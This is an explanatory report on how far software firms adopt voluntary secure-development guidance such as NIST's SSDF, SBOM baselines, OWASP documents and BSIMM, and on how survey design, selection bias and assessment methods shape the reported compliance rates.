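# How Often Software Firms Follow Voluntary Security and Safety Guidelines

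## What the guidelines ask for and how compliance can be measured

Government agencies, standards bodies and non-profit groups publish a great deal of advice for software firms on keeping security flaws out of their products. Most of these guidelines are voluntary, meaning a firm can adopt all of a guideline, part of it or none of it without legal penalty. The share of a defined group of firms that follow a guideline is called a base rate. Forecasters can use it as a starting estimate for a firm or guideline that nobody has measured yet.

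Voluntary guidance on secure software development is about twenty years old. Microsoft built security steps into its development process in 2004. *Secure Software Development Methodologies* (Kudriavtseva and Gadyatskaya, 2022) compared 28 such schemes from companies, governments and academics. Three kinds of guidance matter most for measuring uptake: a framework of development practices from the US standards agency, inventories of software components, and documents from the non-profit OWASP.

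### The Secure Software Development Framework

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Department of Commerce, publishes the Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF). *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.1* (Souppaya, Scarfone and Dodson, 2022) is the latest edition that NIST is known to have finalised. In December 2025, after a presidential order called for an update, NIST released a draft of *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2* (Booth, Ogata and colleagues, 2025) for comment. The draft adds one practice on continuous improvement and one on testing, staging and rolling back updates. NIST planned to finish it by the end of March 2026, but in mid-April its *Secure Software Development Framework SSDF* page still listed version 1.1 as the final text. Since July 2024 NIST has also offered a companion document for developers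 of generative AI models.

The practices fall into four groups: preparing the organisation, protecting the software from tampering, producing well-secured software, and responding to vulnerabilities after release. Each practice consists of tasks, most of which come with examples and references to older documents. In a typical task, PW.7.2, the firm checks its source code against its own secure coding standards, either by having a person read it or by running an analysis tool, and records and sorts every issue in the development team's tracking system.

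Counting the firms that follow NIST's guidelines is difficult because NIST leaves so much to each firm. Booth and colleagues state that the intention is "not to create a checklist to follow". Under task PW.7.1, the firm decides whether to have people read the code, use tools, or both. It also writes its own coding standards and defines terms such as "qualified person" and "well-secured". One firm may have a security specialist read every change while another occasionally runs an automatic scanner, and both can truthfully answer that they follow PW.7.

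### Software bills of materials

A software bill of materials, or SBOM, is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software. Most programs contain libraries that other people wrote, and those libraries contain further libraries. When somebody finds a flaw in a library, a customer with a product's SBOM can check whether the product includes that library.

The current baseline is *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued in July 2026 with 17 partner organisations, including the cyber agencies of Germany, France and Australia. Its central requirement is that every release of a product should have its own SBOM, which should list every component, including the components of components. If information is missing, the SBOM's author should state whether they do not know it or are withholding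 it.

The 2026 baseline replaced a US government text of 2021 that covered only top-level components. According to TechInformed's *SBOM guidance adds detail but no test for missing components*, the minimum also grew from seven data fields to 17, with additions such as a digital signature and licence details. A firm whose SBOMs met the 2021 baseline may fall short of the 2026 one without having changed anything. A figure for firms that "provide SBOMs" is therefore hard to interpret unless the researcher names the baseline.

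The document from CISA and its partners creates no new legal duty and does not cover checks on accuracy and completeness. TechInformed cites a 2023 experiment in which researchers ran six SBOM tools on 26 open-source Java projects and found that the tools could list different components for the same project. Without accuracy and completeness checks, an SBOM file is good evidence that a firm has begun to follow the guidelines, but weak evidence that it meets the requirement to list every component.

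### The OWASP documents

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a non-profit that develops its standards publicly with volunteers. Three of its documents, each with a different purpose, appear repeatedly in studies of uptake.

The Top 10, now in its 2025 edition, ranks the most serious security risks in web applications. OWASP describes it as an "awareness document" and a first step. Broken access control heads the list. According to *OWASP Top Ten 2025*, a guide from the web security company Reflectiz, an application has this flaw when it does not properly enforce limits on what each user may do. For example, a customer signed in to a shop's website might be able to open a stranger's invoice by changing a number in the web address. To prevent this, the developer has to make the application check at every request whether the user may see the record.

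The Top 10 is a list of risks, so a firm cannot comply with it item by item, but a tester can count how many applications have one of the flaws. The count depends on the edition. CPO Magazine reports that the 2025 list adds a category for mishandling exceptional conditions, such as improper error handling, and that injection and two other categories each dropped two places.

The Application Security Verification Standard (ASVS) is a list of requirements that a tester can check one at a time. Version 4.0.3 had 286 of them, according to OWASP's *ASVS requirements*. Version 5.0.0 sorts them into three cumulative levels, and arc42's reference page, *OWASP Application Security Verification Standard (ASVS)*, puts about 20% of the requirements in level 1 and about 50% in level 2. Yardeni (2026), in *What's new in ASVS v5*, explained that the contributors dropped the architectural requirements to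 concentrate on properties of the application. That makes the standard easier to check from outside, since a tester needs access to the software more than knowledge of the firm's habits. A firm's claim to follow ASVS is incomplete unless it gives the level and version. OWASP recommends citing the version with each requirement, because a requirement number alone refers to whatever the latest edition contains.

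The Software Assurance Maturity Model (SAMM) applies to a whole firm rather than a single application. It groups security activities into levels, with the easier ones at the bottom. Kudriavtseva and Gadyatskaya point out that organisations need not reach the top level and should choose a level that fits their needs. A low SAMM score can therefore reflect neglect or a deliberate choice. A similar model, BSIMM, records which activities assessed firms carry out.

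### Why a firm might ignore the advice

Buyers cannot see how secure a program is. Two accounting programs may look the same on screen even though one maker reviewed all its code and the other reviewed none. Buyers then have no reason to pay more for the safer program, so its maker struggles to recover the cost of the review. Others also bear much of the cost of a breach. If attackers steal records through a flaw in the program, the businesses that use it and the people described in the records bear the loss, while the maker may lose little beyond some reputation. Economists call the buyer's problem an information asymmetry and the cost that falls on others an externality. Both lead firms to spend less on security than their customers would want.

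Booth and colleagues argue that a firm pays less for the same level of protection when it deals with security earlier in development, which would give it a financial reason to follow some of the advice. They also accept cost and feasibility as grounds for choosing among the practices. A firm that skips an expensive practice after weighing the risk is using the framework as NIST intended, but a survey question about that practice will record a "no".

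Large customers and legislators can make voluntary practices compulsory. According to TechInformed, a US budget office memorandum of January 2026 allows but does not require federal agencies to write contracts that oblige suppliers to provide an SBOM on request, and the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will make SBOMs compulsory for digital products from December 2027. Once such a contract or law applies to a firm, the firm's compliance is no longer evidence of what firms do voluntarily.

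### From hearing of a guideline to following it

"Following" a guideline can mean several things. Take the SSDF task on code review and a firm with ten development teams:

1. **Aware.** The head of security knows that NIST recommends reviewing code.
2. **Says it follows.** The firm answers "yes" in a survey or a customer's questionnaire.
3. **Has begun.** One team of the ten reviews its changes before release.
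4. **Does it throughout.** All ten teams review every change, including the urgent fix on a Friday evening.
5. **Shown by outside evidence.** Somebody from outside picks fifty recent changes and finds a record of review for each.

Firms do not always go through these steps in order. A firm can say it follows a guideline before any team has started the work. It can also do the work without having heard of the guideline, because NIST assembled the SSDF from existing practice. Booth and colleagues link task PW.7.2, which covers code review, to BSIMM, SAMM and Microsoft's scheme, among others. A firm that has reviewed its code since 2010 but never heard of the SSDF would answer "no" if asked whether it uses the SSDF and "yes" if asked whether it reviews code. Researchers will therefore report different rates for the same firms depending on whether they ask about the document or the practice.

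Self-attestation, a supplier's signed statement that it follows named practices, belongs at the second step. No outsider checks the statement. The SSDF gives the example of a firm that requires such statements from its suppliers. The US government also required them from the makers of software it used, but later withdrew the rule. Signing makes a false answer riskier for the supplier, but it doesn't provide evidence of the work.

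### Reported, assessed and observed uptake

Researchers have three ways of finding out where firms stand. Each reaches a different step.

Reported uptake is the share of respondents who say they follow a practice. It measures the second step. Surveys are cheap and can cover practices that leave no trace outside the firm, such as staff training. Asking about "all teams" or "every release" can bring the answers closer to the fourth step, but the researcher still has only the respondent's word, and the respondent may not know what other teams do.

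Assessed uptake is the share, or the average score, that an outside assessor finds by interviewing the firm's staff. The assessor can ask for examples, compare different teams' accounts and reject vague answers. Task PO.3.3 of the SSDF also asks firms to configure their tools to keep records of security work, which an assessor could examine. But the assessor depends on what the firm chooses to show, and usually on the firm inviting the assessment.

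Observed uptake is the share that a researcher finds by looking for the practice itself in public code, products, websites or documents. It provides the strongest evidence where the practice is publicly visible, because it does not rely on anyone's claims, but it cannot detect what firms keep private. CISA and its partners let firms restrict an SBOM to authorised recipients, so a search of public websites will miss firms that send SBOMs only to customers. Code review leaves visible records in open-source projects but none that an outsider can see in a private codebase. A low observed rate may therefore be partly due to firms that follow the practice out of public view.

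### How one population yields several rates

Even when firms answer honestly, the choice of which firms to count can greatly change the compliance rate. Suppose a researcher surveys all 100 software firms in a country, asking whether they review code for security. Forty answer, and 30 of those say yes. The researcher then visits the 30 and finds that 20 have only begun, in one or two teams, while 10 do it throughout the firm. Six of those 10 can produce records that satisfy an outsider.

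| Firms counted | What counts as a yes | Yes / total | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 40 that answered | Says it reviews code | 30 / 40 | 75% |
| All 100 | Says it reviews code | 30 / 100 | 30% |
| The 40 that answered | Reviews code throughout | 10 / 40 | 25% |
| All 100 | Reviews code throughout | 10 / 100 | 10% |
| All 100 | Has records that satisfy an outsider | 6 / 100 | 6% |

All five rates come from the same 100 firms, and a headline could carry any of them. The 75% describes the firms that answered. The 30% treats every silent firm as a "no", which is also an assumption. Write *p* for the share of "yes" among the 40 that answered and *q* for the share that the researcher would have found among the 60 that did not. The rate for the whole population is then

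0.4*p* + 0.6*q* = 0.30 + 0.6*q*, since *p* is 0.75.

If none of the firms that did not answer the survey review code, the rate is 30%. If one in five do, it is 42%, and if all do, it is 90%. The survey alone cannot narrow that range, and 30% is the minimum only if the 30 firms that reported reviewing code told the truth.

The gap between the 75% and the true rate is selection bias, the error that arises when the firms studied differ from the firms one wants to know about. Here it equals 0.6 × (*p* − *q*), or 33 percentage points when *q* is one in five. It disappears only if the firms that did not reply comply at the same rate as those that did, which is doubtful because a firm with a good security programme has more reason to fill in a form about it. Sending out more forms does not reduce the error. With the same pattern of replies, 400 answers from 1,000 firms would still give 75%. Assessments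 have the same problem when firms volunteer for them, and so do counts in public code, which cover only the developers who publish their work.

The compliance rate also depends on whether the denominator includes firms to which a practice does not apply. Booth and colleagues give the example of software that involves no compiler, the tool that translates source code into a runnable program. Its makers do not need to follow the practice on configuring one. If 20 of the 100 firms use no compiler and 40 of the others follow the practice, the rate is 40% of all firms and 50% of the firms to which the practice applies.

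A researcher must also decide whether to weight firms equally or by their number of users. Equal weighting treats a two-person studio the same as Microsoft, while weighting by users lets a few large suppliers determine the result. Weighting by users is better for measuring how exposed the public is. To predict whether another firm will comply, equal weighting is usually a better starting point, provided that the firms counted resemble the new one.

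## Surveys: what firms say they do

The four surveys below measured reported uptake between 2010 and 2025. None drew a random sample of software firms, so readers need to know how the researchers found their respondents to interpret the figures.

### Secure coding in 2010 and SBOMs in 2021

In early 2010 the consultancy Errata Security asked people in the software industry whether their firms built security into development. Errata put the questionnaire on its website and advertised it on its blog, in tweets and at two security conferences, and 46 people answered (Geer 2010, *Are Companies Actually Using Secure Development Life Cycles?*).

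Of the 46 respondents, 81% had heard of formal methods for secure development, such as Microsoft's. About 57% worked at firms that practised some form of secure coding, according to Dark Reading's *Survey Says*, but only 14 people, or 30%, told Errata that they used a formal method. The other 27% presumably used ad hoc approaches, which Errata Security (2010) found were more popular than Microsoft's method, the most common formal one. Eleven respondents called formal methods too time-consuming, and seven said the methods required too many resources.

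The respondents were probably keener on security than the industry as a whole. Marisa Fagan, who managed projects at Errata, told Geer that the results showed what people who attend big security conferences were thinking. Chris Wysopal of the security company Veracode told Dark Reading that such a "self-selecting group" might explain why 57% of firms in the survey used static analysis tools, which check code without running it. Most of the development teams he talked to did not yet use them formally. Errata also had a stake in the subject, because it wanted the survey to help it make a business case for secure development.

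In the summer of 2021 the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, ran a larger survey about SBOMs. A US presidential order had just named SBOMs as a way to improve cybersecurity. The Linux Foundation (2021) invited IT professionals who understood their organisation's approach to software, and offered them a discount on a conference ticket. The Linux Foundation (2022) reported that 76% of the 412 organisations surveyed were "actively engaged in addressing SBOM needs" and 47% were producing or consuming SBOMs.

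The wording of the questions accounts for much of the difference between 76% and 47%. The original questions appear in the Japanese edition of the full report, *SBOM（ソフトウェア部品表）とサイバーセキュリティへの対応状況* (Hendrick, 2022). The 76% came from "What is your group's current SBOM readiness?" Respondents counted as ready if their group was "addressing" SBOMs in at least a few segments of the business. In response to a later question about producing SBOMs, 48% of organisations said they did so in at least a few segments, and 21% did so in nearly all segments or as standard practice.

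The 47% figure is misleading. Hendrick merged the 48% of organisations that produce SBOMs and the 46% that consume them into one figure, which appears to be their average. The share that produce or consume SBOMs cannot be below 48%.

Hendrick expected that people from the Foundation's own community might bias the results, so he recruited a second group through a market research company, which supplied 222 of the 412 respondents left after screening. The two groups differed significantly on most questions. In the Foundation's group, 51% were familiar or very familiar with the term SBOM, compared with 76% in the paid panel. Hendrick gave a margin of error of 4.1 percentage points for the whole sample, but the two groups differed by 25 points on this question. The margin of error accounts only for random sampling error, and neither group was a random sample of the world's software firms.

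Hendrick argued that the Foundation's less informed contacts made the overall results conservative. The results are conservative compared with the paid panel alone, but not necessarily compared with all firms, because he screened both groups for seniority and IT experience.

### Frameworks that firms write for themselves

The 2010 survey left open what firms were doing if they used a secure coding method that wasn't a published one. Wee, Kudriavtseva and Gadyatskaya of Leiden University looked into this in *I have heard of it* (2024), using a survey and then interviews. They ran the survey in March and April 2022 and found respondents through personal contacts, LinkedIn and Reddit. Of the 67 respondents, 37 answered all the key questions. Most were in Singapore or the Netherlands, most worked for large organisations, and 22 had more than ten years of IT experience.

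The researchers presented six published frameworks, including Microsoft's, an OWASP scheme called CLASP and a NIST guide to systems security engineering. The SSDF was not one of the six, although respondents could name others. All but four of the 37 respondents knew at least one of the frameworks, but 21 said their projects used a custom framework that their organisation had put together.

The paper's discussion gives a different split of 44% formal, 44% custom and 12% with no defined framework. This does not match the count of 21 of 37 (57%), and the paper does not explain why. On either count, custom frameworks were at least as common as formal ones.

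Wee and colleagues then interviewed eight practitioners about nine projects. None of the projects had adopted a published framework in full, two used a custom one, and the other seven had nothing the interviewee would call a framework. Four of the eight practitioners could not describe or name any framework, although one of the four had heard of such frameworks. Wee and colleagues suggest that the survey found more awareness because its questions were multiple-choice, and people recognise a name on a list more easily than they recall one. The survey and interview groups were also small and only partly overlapped, so chance may explain some of the gap.

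The interviews also showed that a respondent may know little about the rest of a firm. One requirements manager believed that the technical staff followed a framework but did not know which one. A project manager said that their own project, which used bought-in software, followed only some security activities, while other projects in the same organisation had a customised framework. That organisation's survey answer would therefore depend on who responded.

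Langstrof and Sabau (2024) found the same preference for home-made methods when they interviewed people at 20 companies in the German software industry for *The current state of security*. The companies used many of the recommended techniques, but often without building them fully into formal, standardised processes.

Whether a custom framework counts as compliance depends on the guideline. NIST expects firms to choose among the SSDF's practices according to risk and cost, so a firm can follow the SSDF through its own process. One Leiden interviewee described doing much the same with other frameworks, picking the most suitable activities from several. Each ASVS level, however, is a fixed set of requirements, so a firm that drops one level 2 requirement from its own version, even for good reasons, does not meet level 2.

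The case against counting every custom framework is that a firm can leave out whatever is expensive and still call the rest a framework. Figures from Wee and colleagues suggest that the contents do vary. Among the projects with custom frameworks, 12 carried out security design reviews, 10 reviewed code and 6 did threat modelling (working out in advance how an attacker might approach the software). There were either 21 of these projects or 16, the number implied by the paper's 44%, so between 38% and 52% of the custom frameworks lacked code review, which is one of the SSDF's tasks.

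The best solution is to compare a firm's activities with the guideline's tasks one by one, regardless of how the firm labels its framework. Otherwise, counting only formal frameworks will understate compliance with flexible guidance such as the SSDF, and counting every custom framework will overstate it.

Of the 29 respondents who answered a question about enforcement, 13 said their projects enforced their framework almost fully, and nine said they enforced about 75% of its practices. The main reasons for falling short were lack of time, lack of guidance and cost.

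### ENISA's survey of SBOM adoption

The most detailed recent figures come from *SBOM Adoption State of Play* (June 2026), by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. ENISA surveyed organisations at the end of 2025 to find out how they were preparing for the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA), which applies in full from December 2027.

ENISA received 334 responses, about 88% of them from private companies. Roughly 65% came from organisations with more than 250 employees, and only 16% from firms with fewer than 50. About 65% of respondents operated mainly within the EU. More than 80% were companies that the CRA affects directly.

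At least some of the respondents heard of the survey because they were already tracking the law. In *ENISA SBOM Survey*, Rico forwarded the link to a regulatory compliance mailing list run by the Eclipse Foundation, an open-source organisation, and encouraged members to use the chance "to speak up". ENISA suggests that large firms answered in greater numbers because they have the staff to prepare early and had taken part in consultations on the law. ENISA has a separate questionnaire for smaller firms, the *SME Cyber Resilience Act Survey*.

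Even in this well-informed group, the adoption rate depends heavily on how much a firm must do to count:

| What respondents said about their organisation | Share |
|---|---|
| It has at least begun to adopt SBOMs | 78% |
| It has partly or fully automated SBOM generation for each release or build | 74% |
| It has adopted SBOMs broadly in its products, or gone further | 34% |
| It has a mature process, fully supported by automation | 9% |

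The 78% includes the 44% of organisations that were still running a pilot or had limited adoption. The 34% is the 25% that reported broad adoption plus the 9% that had a mature process. A firm that makes SBOMs for one product line out of twenty could truthfully place itself in the first row.

The 9% is the closest match to the central requirement of the 2026 baseline from CISA and its partners, an SBOM for every release. It is only an approximation because ENISA did not check any SBOMs. Of the respondents, 44% used CycloneDX and 29% used SPDX, the two common standards, but 17% used a proprietary format and 11% used no standard format, so some SBOMs would fail on format alone.

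About a quarter of firms with fewer than 50 employees said they had a mature process, compared with 6% of large organisations. These small firms made up 16% of the sample but, judging by ENISA's percentages, close to half of the mature group. One likely reason is that some of them sell SBOM tools. Providing SBOM tools or services was the second most common way that firms in the smallest size class worked with SBOMs. The rate among ordinary small software firms is probably much lower.

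### How much the coming law matters

ENISA asked whether the CRA had influenced decisions to invest in SBOM tools and automation. Of the respondents, 43% said the law had "significantly accelerated" investment, 29% reported a moderate influence, and almost 20% said it had played no part.

These answers are respondents' own accounts of cause and effect. Firms cannot observe what they would have spent without the EU law, and a security manager who already wanted the tools may have used the law to win a budget. Estimating the law's effect would require comparing these firms with similar ones outside its reach, or comparing counts from before and after the law. Its influence is still plausible, since 28% of respondents, and 36% of those in large organisations, considered SBOMs a "mandatory burden".

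The 78% is probably too high to use as a base rate for guidelines with no law behind them. The SBOM requirement did not yet apply when firms answered, so their work was strictly voluntary, but most of them knew that SBOMs would become compulsory within about two years.

Firms' predictions of their own behaviour may also be unreliable. The Linux Foundation's *Software Bill of Materials (SBOM) and Cybersecurity* (2022) forecast that 78% of organisations would produce or consume SBOMs in 2022 and 88% in 2023. Hendrick added organisations that planned to start to those that had already started. About two years after the 88% was due, ENISA found that 78% of its respondents had begun. The samples differ, so this is not a proper test of the forecast, but ENISA's respondents were mostly large firms facing a legal deadline, and one would expect their rate to be higher.

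ENISA also forecasts, again from respondents' own estimates, that 79% of organisations will reach the SBOM maturity the CRA demands by the time it fully applies. A third expected to be ready within 12 months and another 24% within 18, for a total of 57%. The other 22 percentage points must come from the 30% who said they needed two years or more, and two years from the end of 2025 leaves them almost no time to spare.

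### Why suppliers and buyers give different answers

Most organisations in ENISA's survey both make and buy software. When ENISA asked how often they receive SBOMs from the manufacturers of the commercial products they buy, 39% said never, 39% said rarely and 2% said always. Yet 78% of the same respondents had begun to adopt SBOMs, most commonly by producing them for their own software.

Both sets of answers can be accurate, because a firm can produce an SBOM for every release and send none to customers. A firm preparing for the CRA might do this, since the regulation requires a manufacturer to keep the SBOM in its technical documentation and give it to the authorities on request, but not to publish it. Few customers insist on receiving one. Only 10% of respondents had made SBOMs mandatory in their supplier contracts, although 37% required them case by case.

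Suppliers and buyers also count different things. A supplier with one pilot project answers that it has begun, while a buyer answers about all the products it purchases, most of which are not in any pilot.

A worked example shows how far apart these differences can push the two figures. Suppose 100 suppliers each sell ten products, and the suppliers divide as ENISA's respondents did: 22 have not begun, 44 are at the pilot stage, 25 have adopted SBOMs broadly and 9 have a mature process. ENISA did not ask how many products each stage covers, so assume that a pilot covers one product in ten, broad adoption covers seven and a mature process covers all ten. The number of products with an SBOM is then

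44 × 1 + 25 × 7 + 9 × 10 = 309 out of 1,000, or about 31%.

Now suppose suppliers send customers one in ten of the SBOMs they make, so that about 3.1% of products arrive with one. A buyer of 20 randomly chosen products would then have about a 53% chance of receiving no SBOM, or (1 − 0.031)^20, and about a 34% chance of receiving exactly one. Roughly half of the buyers would answer "never" and most of the others "rarely", even though 78 of the 100 suppliers had truthfully said they had begun.

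If the suppliers sent buyers every SBOM they made, 31% of products would arrive with one, and fewer than one such buyer in a thousand would receive none. The actual buyers' answers are therefore hard to explain unless suppliers don't share many of the SBOMs they make, or the suppliers that ENISA did not reach are far less likely to make them.

The suppliers' figure is more likely than the buyers' to be too high, because respondents have a reason to describe their own firm favourably but little reason to flatter their suppliers. The buyers' figure may be somewhat too low, because a supplier may post SBOMs on a customer website that the respondent has never visited, or send them to a different department. Many respondents did not know whether or how their own organisation used SBOMs.

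The suppliers' figure is more useful for forecasting whether firms will start work on a new guideline. The buyers' figure is better for judging whether customers will see any benefit, though the SBOMs they receive may still be poor. In ENISA's survey, 45% of organisations said that no more than a quarter of their suppliers met their SBOM requirements, and the most common complaint was that the lists were incomplete.

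### What survey answers leave out

The four surveys don't show how firms that did not answer would have replied. All of them relied at least partly on open invitations, so nobody knows how many people saw the invitation and ignored it. Bounds like those in the earlier 100-firm example are almost useless here. If the CRA applied to 10,000 manufacturers, a number chosen only for illustration, the 78% in ENISA's survey that had begun would be about 261 of them. The true share could then be anywhere from 2.6%, if no firm outside the survey had begun, to 99.3%, if every firm outside it had.

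The true figure is probably below 78%. ENISA found that ignorance of SBOMs was concentrated among organisations that were not yet sure whether the CRA applied to them, and such organisations have little reason to answer a survey about it. In addition, 30 of the 67 people who responded to the Leiden survey did not answer all the key questions about frameworks, and they may have been the ones whose projects had none. Another survey suggests that the Leiden group was unusual. According to TechCentral.ie's *One in three software development professionals unaware of secure practices* (2024), the Linux Foundation and the Open Source Security Foundation found that almost a third of software development professionals were not familiar with secure development practices.

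Respondents may also make their firms look better than they are. *Do your developers know that?* (2026), an article based on a global survey about coders' workplaces, warns that organisations may claim to prioritise secure development without supporting it, and reports gaps in practice, culture and training. In an earlier survey cited by Wee and colleagues, Ryan, Roedig and Stol found that developers often reported using a security practice without spending much time on it. ENISA kept its responses confidential, which removes some of the temptation to exaggerate. But a firm that hopes for more official help or a less strict law has a reason to exaggerate its difficulties.

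Vague survey wording can raise the figures even when respondents answer honestly. A firm could say it is "addressing SBOMs" after a single meeting. "Partly or fully automated" puts a firm with one script in the same group as a firm whose build system attaches an SBOM to every release. Surveyors could reduce this problem by asking for counts that respondents would have to look up, such as how many of a firm's last ten releases had an SBOM.

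## Assessments inside security-focused firms

Vague survey wording matters less when an outside assessor decides what counts as a "yes". The longest-running record of such assessments is the Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM), which Gary McGraw, Sammy Migues and Brian Chess created in 2008. Black Duck, a company that sells application security tools, now publishes it.

### How a BSIMM assessment works

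Firms volunteer for a BSIMM assessment and pay for it. A firm must already have a software security group, a team that manages security work across all its software. According to *Infiltrating Security into Development* (Weir, Migues and colleagues, 2021), the assessors hold about 20 interviews with the group's leader and some of its members, people who carry out the security work, and people whose jobs the security rules affect. The assessment takes about a month of one consultant's time.

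The assessors then record a yes or a no for each activity on a list. The list had 121 activities in 2020 and 128 in BSIMM15, the fifteenth edition. According to Black Duck's *BSIMM14* (2023), a firm gets credit only if the activity covers enough of the organisation, is formal enough to be repeatable, and goes deep enough to manage the risk. A firm where one team in ten reviews its code would get a no for mandatory code review, although it could truthfully say in a survey that it had begun reviewing code.

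BSIMM records what firms do, and a firm does not have to aim for every activity on its list. In BSIMM15 the most common scores were between 31 and 40 activities, according to Black Duck's datasheet *Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM)*. The share of firms that carry out a particular activity is therefore a more useful base rate than firms' total scores.

Assessors would still struggle to detect an exaggeration that everyone they interview repeats.

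### Growth after 2015

Weir and colleagues analysed 322 assessments of 211 companies, which the BSIMM team carried out between 2008 and April 2020. They kept only the 43 activities that developers, testers and IT staff are responsible for, and sorted them into prevention (keeping flaws out of the software), detection (finding existing flaws) and response (dealing with flaws found after release).

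The study found that the average number of activities per firm fluctuated and drifted downwards before 2015, then rose steadily. By the final year, firms were doing about twice as many prevention activities as in 2015 and about 30% more detection activities.

The rise is less certain than the size of the dataset suggests. Weir and colleagues planned to test for steady growth over the whole period, but the data did not meet the test's assumptions. They chose the comparison with 2015 after seeing the data, and they call the result indicative. The mix of firms also changed. They suggest that the early participants were varied organisations with uneven interest in security, which could explain the erratic figures before 2015, and that the mix may have been more stable afterwards.

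If the rise is real, the current guidelines did not cause it, because the data end in April 2020, before the 2021 US presidential order on software security and the 2022 release of SSDF version 1.1. Weir and colleagues point instead to regulation and growing cyber threats.

Twelve developer activities each appeared in at least 65% of assessments since 2015, while the next most common appeared in 47%. The most common were basic host and network security (89%), hiring outside penetration testers to attack the software and find its flaws (86%), and reviewing security features such as login (84%). In 88% of assessments, the 12 made up more than half of the developer activities the firm carried out. An SBOM for deployed software appeared in only 8% of assessments, and enforcement of coding standards appeared in 1%.

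Only two of the 12 are prevention activities. Weir and colleagues attribute this to cost, since a manager can more easily justify fixing a known flaw than spending money to avoid flaws that might never have occurred. Firms that were assessed more than once also tended to add prevention activities later than detection activities, though the difference was small.

### Practices that firms dropped

Most studies of uptake measure it at a single point in time, so they cannot show whether firms keep the practices they adopt. Weir and colleagues could look for practices that firms had dropped, because 70 of the 211 companies had more than one assessment, with a median gap of two and a half years.

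| Practice | Dropped between assessments |
|---|---|
| Publishing guides to secure installation | 19% |
| Basing tests on security requirements | 17% |
| Using secure coding standards | 16% |
| Giving penetration testers full information | 15% |
| Mandatory code review for all projects | 13% |

Mandatory code review was also among the most commonly adopted practices, with 20% of firms adding it. The paper does not specify which group these percentages are based on. If the 13% that dropped the practice is a share of the firms that had it, about one in eight of them gave it up. If it is a share of all repeat assessments, more than a third of the firms that had the practice would have given it up, since only 35% of assessments since 2015 found it.

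Weir and colleagues interpret the losses as a sign that firms were handing security to developers. Three of the five practices are rules that a security group imposes on developers, and such rules matter less once developers take responsibility for security. Some firms may therefore still review their code without a central rule requiring it. Others may have stopped to save money. In 2023 Black Duck reported falls of 18% to 31% in three activities that depend on scarce experts, and blamed economic conditions. Part of the change may also be measurement error, because a new assessor who interviews different people can reach a different conclusion about the same firm.

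Black Duck's own comparison is more encouraging. Among the 130 firms in BSIMM14, 49 had been through at least two assessments, on average 33.5 months apart. Scores rose at 44 firms, stayed the same at two and fell at three. The average gain was 13.1 activities, or 40%. The number of firms with mandatory code review rose from 13 to 26.

These totals show only the net change. A rise from 13 to 26 could mean that 13 firms adopted code review and none dropped it, or that 18 adopted it and five dropped it. Firms that give up on security altogether are also likely to be missing from the data. Black Duck removes firms whose data are out of date, including 23 in 2023, and a firm that has closed its security programme has little reason to pay for another assessment. The rate of abandonment is probably higher than either comparison suggests.

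An adoption rate overestimates the share of today's adopters who will still follow the practice in three years. A forecaster also needs an abandonment rate, and the BSIMM data are among the few that include one.

### Adoption in the latest editions

BSIMM15 covers 121 firms. The figures below come from Black Duck's scorecard.

| Activity | Firms | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Has an incident response team or works with one | 111 | 92% |
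| Has security checkpoints in development | 109 | 90% |
| Uses automated code review tools | 106 | 88% |
| Makes code review mandatory for all projects | 75 | 62% |
| Gives staff basic security awareness training | 62 | 51% |
| Protects the integrity of its code | 51 | 42% |
| Creates SBOMs for deployed software | 25 | 21% |

Some of the high figures are for undemanding activities. To get credit for checkpoints, a firm has to decide where they belong and collect the information needed for a decision. *Building Security in Maturity Model (BSIMM) Version 9*, the 2018 edition, gives the example of a security group that collects test results before every release but does not judge them. Enforcing the checkpoints is a separate activity. Among the 49 firms that Black Duck compared in 2023, 45 had checkpoints at their second assessment, but only 25 enforced them.

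The figures are also partly out of date, because each edition pools assessments from several years. In BSIMM14, only 32 of the 130 firms had been assessed in the previous 12 months.

SBOM adoption differed greatly between industries. In BSIMM14, a third of technology firms and a third of connected-device makers created SBOMs for deployed software, compared with four of the 33 independent software vendors (12%) and none of the 10 healthcare firms or 15 insurers. Most SBOM guidance addresses software vendors.

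BSIMM16, the latest edition, covers 111 organisations. Black Duck (2026) reported that "nearly 30% more organizations" were producing SBOMs, a relative increase over the previous figure. This would put adoption at about 27% if the increase is in the share of firms, or about 29% if it is in the number of firms, since the pool shrank from 121 to 111. Both estimates are far below the 78% of respondents who told ENISA that they had at least begun, mainly because BSIMM assessors do not count pilots.

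Part of the growth was probably not voluntary. Black Duck's *BSIMM16 Report* (2026) attributes it to the US government's self-attestation requirements, and the company notes elsewhere that SBOM use rose especially among firms that supply the US government.

### Nine firms and the software supply chain

Few BSIMM activities deal with the software supply chain, meaning the outside components that go into a product and the systems that build it. Attackers have increasingly targeted both. In the SolarWinds attack, they tampered with the company's build system to insert malicious code, which customers received inside the product.

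*Establishing a Baseline of Software Supply Chain Security Task Adoption* (Williams and Migues, 2025) measured how far firms had adopted the defences, using 73 tasks from a framework that merges ten earlier sets of guidance, including the SSDF. In 2022 and 2023 Williams interviewed 61 practitioners at nine companies in the United States and Europe, seven of which had thousands of employees. The interviews averaged 75 minutes. Usually more than one person at a company answered for each task, so that she could check the answers against each other.

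Instead of a yes or a no, each company received one of five scores per task:

- 0 if it had not started
- 0.25 if it was looking into the task or one team was trying it
- 0.5 if it was making progress, for example with a tool that several engineers used
- 0.75 if some teams had fully adopted the task and others were following
- 1 if it had implemented the task

Williams and Migues reviewed the scores with each company, which could provide evidence for changing them. They then averaged the nine scores for each task.

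| Task | Average score |
|---|---|
| Authentication in the development environment | 1.00 |
| Automated security scanning tools | 0.97 |
| Security training for each role | 0.97 |
| Vulnerability disclosure | 0.86 |
| Delivering an SBOM | 0.19 |
| Monitoring the build process for intrusions | 0.18 |
| Producing an attestation | 0.17 |
| Preventing developers from bypassing the vetting of components | 0.14 |
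| Requiring signed commits | 0.08 |
| Using the SBOMs of components | 0.03 |
| Reproducible builds | 0.03 |

A signed commit is a code change that carries its author's cryptographic signature, so others can check who made it. A reproducible build is one a firm can repeat and compare bit by bit to confirm that nobody has inserted anything. The paper gives attestation an average score of 0.07 in its full list of tasks but 0.17 in its ranking of the least adopted tasks. If all nine companies received a score, only 0.17 is possible, because nine scores in steps of 0.25 cannot average 0.07.

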